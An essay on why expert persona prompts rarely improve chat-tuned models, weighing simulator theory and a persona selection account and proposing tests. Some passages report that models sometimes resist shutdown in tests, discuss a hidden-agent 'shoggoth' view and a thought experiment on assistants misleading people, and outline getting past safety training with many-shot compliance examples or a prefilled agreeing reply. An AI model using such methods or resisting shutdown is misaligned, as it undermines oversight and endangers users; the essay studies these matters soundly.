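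Their paper is about base models. They call the effect of chat tuning on the metaphor "unclear" and warn that the distinction between simulator and simulacrum may start to break down. So an expert prompt that does nothing for a chat assistant doesn't contradict them.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) compare a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show, where the camera stands for the process that collects text from the internet. A prompt is like a picture the camera has already taken, and the model infers what kind of world would produce it. They doubt that a large model simulates only the writer of a text, because what people write depends on their surroundings.

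Hubinger and colleagues also broadly accept Janus's thesis that a predictor can imitate characters with any goal. Under the same thesis, a character can be far less capable than the model, but not more capable. This predicts part of the pattern in the tests, where unskilled characters lowered scores more than skilled ones raised them. Hubinger and colleagues treat chat tuning as another way of telling the model what to predict, but they aren't sure that this is the best description of training on human feedback.

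In *the void*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025) writes that developers started from a very thin description of the assistant character, and models filled in the rest, partly from what people write about chatbots. In the discussion of *the void*, nostalgebraist keeps the older distinction that "the LLM is a simulator while the character is a simulacrum." A thin description might not specify how much chemistry the assistant knows, and an expert prompt could then fill that gap. On this account the null results are a little surprising, unless training had already filled that gap.

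Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short summary of the theory by Marks and colleagues, suggests that it had. According to the summary, the later stage of training promotes responses in which the Assistant is "knowledgeable and helpful". Marks and colleagues describe this as updating on evidence. A base model has many hypotheses about the Assistant, for instance that it is helpful, rude or manipulative, and each training example adds weight to those that predicted the approved reply and takes weight from the others. A range of possible Assistants remains, so a prompt can still shift the character. How far it shifts depends on how much doubt is left about the Assistant's competence.

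### Is a chat-tuned model still a simulator?

Marks and colleagues describe a popular view opposed to simulator theories, in which the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask it could take off. Networks can learn to pursue goals without imitating anyone, since some became superhuman at chess and Go without any human games. Other critics expect characters learned from text to lose their influence once models become capable enough. The usual reply is that predicting people already requires predicting purposeful behavior, so later training will probably build on that ability instead of starting again.

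Marks and colleagues report evidence against both extremes. When they prompted Claude Opus 4.6 with "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat formatting, it continued with the configuration code of a programming notebook. A base model might do the same, and the output shows no sign of a hidden agent with plans.

But tuned models aren't pure text predictors either, because the Assistant's preferences can affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. In another experiment, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip will decide between a probability puzzle, which Claude likes, and a harmful programming task, which it dislikes. The text breaks off before the user gives the result. Claude completed the user's sentence with the side that led to the puzzle 88 percent of the time and with the other side 1 percent of the time. Over many variants, its base model typically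 gave the two sides about equal probability.

A reader of *the void* also objects that the character a model absorbs may differ from the one its developers tried to train, since models sometimes resist shutdown in tests although the assistant says it wouldn't. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist finds that the characters have become less coherent as models have become more capable. If that impression is right, newer assistants may be less settled than the persona selection model implies, which would make them easier to change with a prompt.

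Expert prompts do little to settle whether the Assistant is a mask worn by an underlying agent (the "shoggoth") or a character the model simulates, because both views predict that such prompts will seldom help a chat-tuned model. On the first view, the knowledge belongs to the agent, and a new mask adds nothing to it. On the second, training has already selected a character that answers well, so telling it that it is an expert adds little.

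### When a description becomes a request

To a base model, "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase" is evidence about how the document continues, though it may be poor evidence. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a prompt can only give the model an observation, not make a fact true. For example, they would like to tell a model that an article had actually appeared at nytimes.com, which is different from putting the words "New York Times" above it. Similarly, a document that calls a translator "masterful" may still contain a bad translation.

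In a chat, the sentence "You are an expert tax lawyer" appears in the system message or the user's turn, so someone other than the Assistant wrote it. The model has also learned from tuning that the next turn belongs to the Assistant, whatever the earlier text contains. The sentence is therefore weak evidence of how competent the next speaker is, and better evidence about the person who typed it, who probably wants a detailed, professional answer.

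Bayes' rule makes the difference precise. A prompt shifts the model's weights toward a careful answerer only if this ratio is above 1:

P(prompt | careful answerer) / P(prompt | careless answerer)

In a document, the ratio for "masterful translator" may well be above 1, because people use the phrase more often before good translations than before bad ones. But users type "You are an expert" in a chat without knowing whether the assistant is careful or careless, so the ratio is about 1 and the weights hardly change.

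This change alone could remove the accuracy benefit, even if the tuned model had plenty of unused skill and could still imitate careful and careless writers equally well. The model would respond to the request by giving the user what they seem to want, which is mostly a matter of tone, terminology and detail. The results of the style tests are close to this.

The model can also obey the request by having the Assistant play a lawyer. Marks and colleagues consider such arrangements, in which one persona acts out another. The models in the Assistant Axis study did roughly this when they took on a profession but still described themselves as AI. Like the actor playing a professor of geography, the Assistant couldn't play someone who knows more than it does.

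The argument has a limit, since tuned models have also learned from examples in which the Assistant accepted a role. If careful answers followed those requests in training, the models may have learned to answer more carefully when given a role. Whether this happened depends on the training data, which the makers of commercial models mostly don't publish.

Text in the Assistant's own voice should work differently, because it shows how the Assistant behaves. Marks and colleagues use this to explain a way around a model's safety training. If the prompt contains many examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests, the model tends to comply with the next one too. Starting the Assistant's reply with "Sure, I'm happy to help" can have a similar effect. So evidence in the prompt can still change the model's picture of the Assistant after tuning, but a user's description may be the wrong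 kind of evidence.

The ChatGPT role-play study may contain a milder case, because its role prompt worked better on the last-letter puzzle once ChatGPT had accepted the role in its own words. But any polite exchange produced part of that benefit.

A researcher could separate the two readings by testing one tuned model both in an ordinary chat that gives it an expert role and in a plain document, without chat markers, that attributes the answers to an expert. Each format needs a control that makes the task equally clear without claiming expertise. If the expert wording raised accuracy only in the plain document, the chat format would probably be why it doesn't help in the chat, since the model's weights would be the same in both. The coin experiment suggests that the plain document wouldn't completely turn the model back into a base model.

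### What each explanation implies

Suppose first that the assistant is already the best available character. The simulator picture is then consistent with expert wording helping a base model more than a tuned one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Careful answerers get 80 percent of questions right, careless ones get 70 percent, and expert wording is three times as likely to accompany a careful answerer. If a base model starts with 20 percent of its probability on careful answerers, expert wording raises that to 43 percent, and accuracy rises from 72 to 74.3 percent. If a tuned model starts at 98 percent, the same wording raises that to 99.3 percent, and accuracy rises by about 0.1 points. The wording is equally strong evidence in both models, but the tuned model gains less because tuning has already put nearly all its probability on careful answerers.

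If this explanation is true, the picture survives, but it needs amending if tuning also teaches the Assistant things that no earlier character could do. The persona selection model allows for this. For example, no character in the original training text knew Anthropic's format for using software tools. Marks and colleagues cite conflicting evidence about how often this happens. In one study, models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes during later training, while in another, small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. An Assistant with such skills might do worse when a prompt steers it toward an ordinary human expert. This is speculation, but it is one way an expert persona could lower accuracy without interfering with recall.

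If personas change only style, knowledge belongs to the model more than to the character. Simulator theories can accept most of this. *preface to simulacra and simulators*, which defends Janus's early work, says that a chatbot's knowledge comes mostly from the predictive training of its base model. Shanahan and colleagues write that the simulator's capacity is at least the sum of its simulacra's capacities. Neither claim implies that naming a better character will bring out more of the model's knowledge or capacity.

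The harder result for these theories to explain is that a model told it was a kindergartener solved exam questions about as well as one told it was a university teacher. A faithful simulation of a five-year-old shouldn't be able to do calculus. If the Assistant solved the questions and only imitated how a child talks, the role prompt didn't change who was answering, so choosing a character by prompt can't achieve much.

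Characters that come from training can have more effect on the content of a model's answers. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds. Although the training examples concerned only birds, the model then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, stating for instance that the United States has 38 states. Their explanation is that someone who uses those names is more likely to be from that period, so the training shifted the model's character and, with it, the facts the model stated.

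If GPT-3's early gains came from task location, as the third explanation holds, there was hardly any expertise effect for chat tuning to remove, and the puzzle is weak evidence for any theory. Simulator theories, like any account on which GPT-3 predicts text, predict that a bare French sentence may lead to more French, because some documents continue that way. The chess model is better evidence for simulation than the translation scores, because changing its internal estimate of skill changed how well it played.

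Two new tests would help separate these explanations. One is the plain-document test. The other fills the Assistant's earlier turns with either expert-quality answers or equally correct answers that sound like a layperson's, and compares the results. Both sets of examples would then reveal the task equally well.

| Explanation | Expert wording in a plain document, tuned model | Expert-sounding earlier answers in a chat | If true, simulator theories |
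|---|---|---|---|
| The Assistant is already the best character | Possible gain | No change | survive |
| The chat format turns evidence into a request | Gain | Gain | survive |
| Personas change only style | No change | No change | overstate what a character controls |
| Expert prompts only located the task | No change | No change | gain or lose little |

The first row is marked only "possible" because the Assistant's competence may carry over to plain documents, as its preferences did in the coin experiment. The last two rows are identical, so these two tests can't distinguish between their explanations.

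The usual test adds "You are an expert" to a chat and finds no change, which fits every row of the table and also the shoggoth view. More such findings would give a better estimate of how small the effect is without favoring any theory. Larger effects don't settle much either. A gain could come from a better character or from a hint in the prompt. A loss could mean that the model portrayed the Assistant badly or dropped the character altogether, and Marks and colleagues explicitly allow for both. They acknowledge that it is often hard to judge whether a given behavior supports their account, and accuracy under an expert role is a good example.

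### Does a model playing a novice still have the right answer?

Marks and colleagues imagine a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may believe it too. If a model playing a novice is like the first case, the simulator has knowledge that the simulacrum doesn't show.

A prompt can't change a model's weights, so the correct answer is still there when the model plays a novice. It is harder to tell whether that answer is active inside the network while the model gives a wrong one.

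In another thought experiment from Marks and colleagues, a model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write as an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Marks and colleagues use the example to show how an assistant could mislead people without any character lying. It also suggests two ways a model could play a novice. The right answer would probably be active and then suppressed if the novice is like the lying Alice, but the model might never retrieve it if the novice is like Bob.

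The evidence from probes tends to support suppression, though none of it comes from a chat model playing a novice on ordinary exam questions. The results for the small arithmetic networks and Llama's historical figures fit this explanation, but those for the political personas don't. The chess model only partly fits, because the skill vector showed that the model was able to play better, but not that it had found the better move before playing a worse one.

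Tuned models can write down a right answer and then contradict it. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, began its reply by saying the sum was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suspect that it was combining two conflicting traits of the Assistant, a habit of answering "no" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions and a tendency to be knowledgeable. This example didn't involve a novice role, but it shows that a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean the model failed to find the right one.

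Shanahan and colleagues offer an easier test that requires no access to the model's internals. When the user regenerates the reply, a model that is making something up will vary its answer, while one with a false fact in its weights will repeat it. In their example, a model trained before the 2022 World Cup final would keep naming France as the champions. A model playing a deceiver may also repeat itself, but asking the same question in a different context can expose it. If a model playing a novice gave scattered wrong answers, that would suggest guessing. If it gave the same wrong answer every time, then the right one once the role was removed, that would suggest it was deliberately portraying a common mistake. The test can't show whether the right answer was active while the model was playing the novice.

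A direct test would start with questions that a chat model reliably answers correctly when given no role. Researchers would train a probe to identify the correct option on these, then have the model answer them as a novice and apply the probe only to the questions it now gets wrong. They would also need to apply the probe to questions the model never gets right. If the probe succeeded on those too, it would be computing the answers itself rather than reading them from the model.

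If the probe still found the right answer nearly every time, the model would be working out the answer but leaving it out of the novice's reply. An expert role could then help only where the default assistant also left out answers the model had worked out, and there is little reason to think this happens often. If the probe usually failed to find the right answer, the role would be changing what the model retrieves. That result would be more favorable to simulator theories, and an expert role might then retrieve facts that the default assistant misses.
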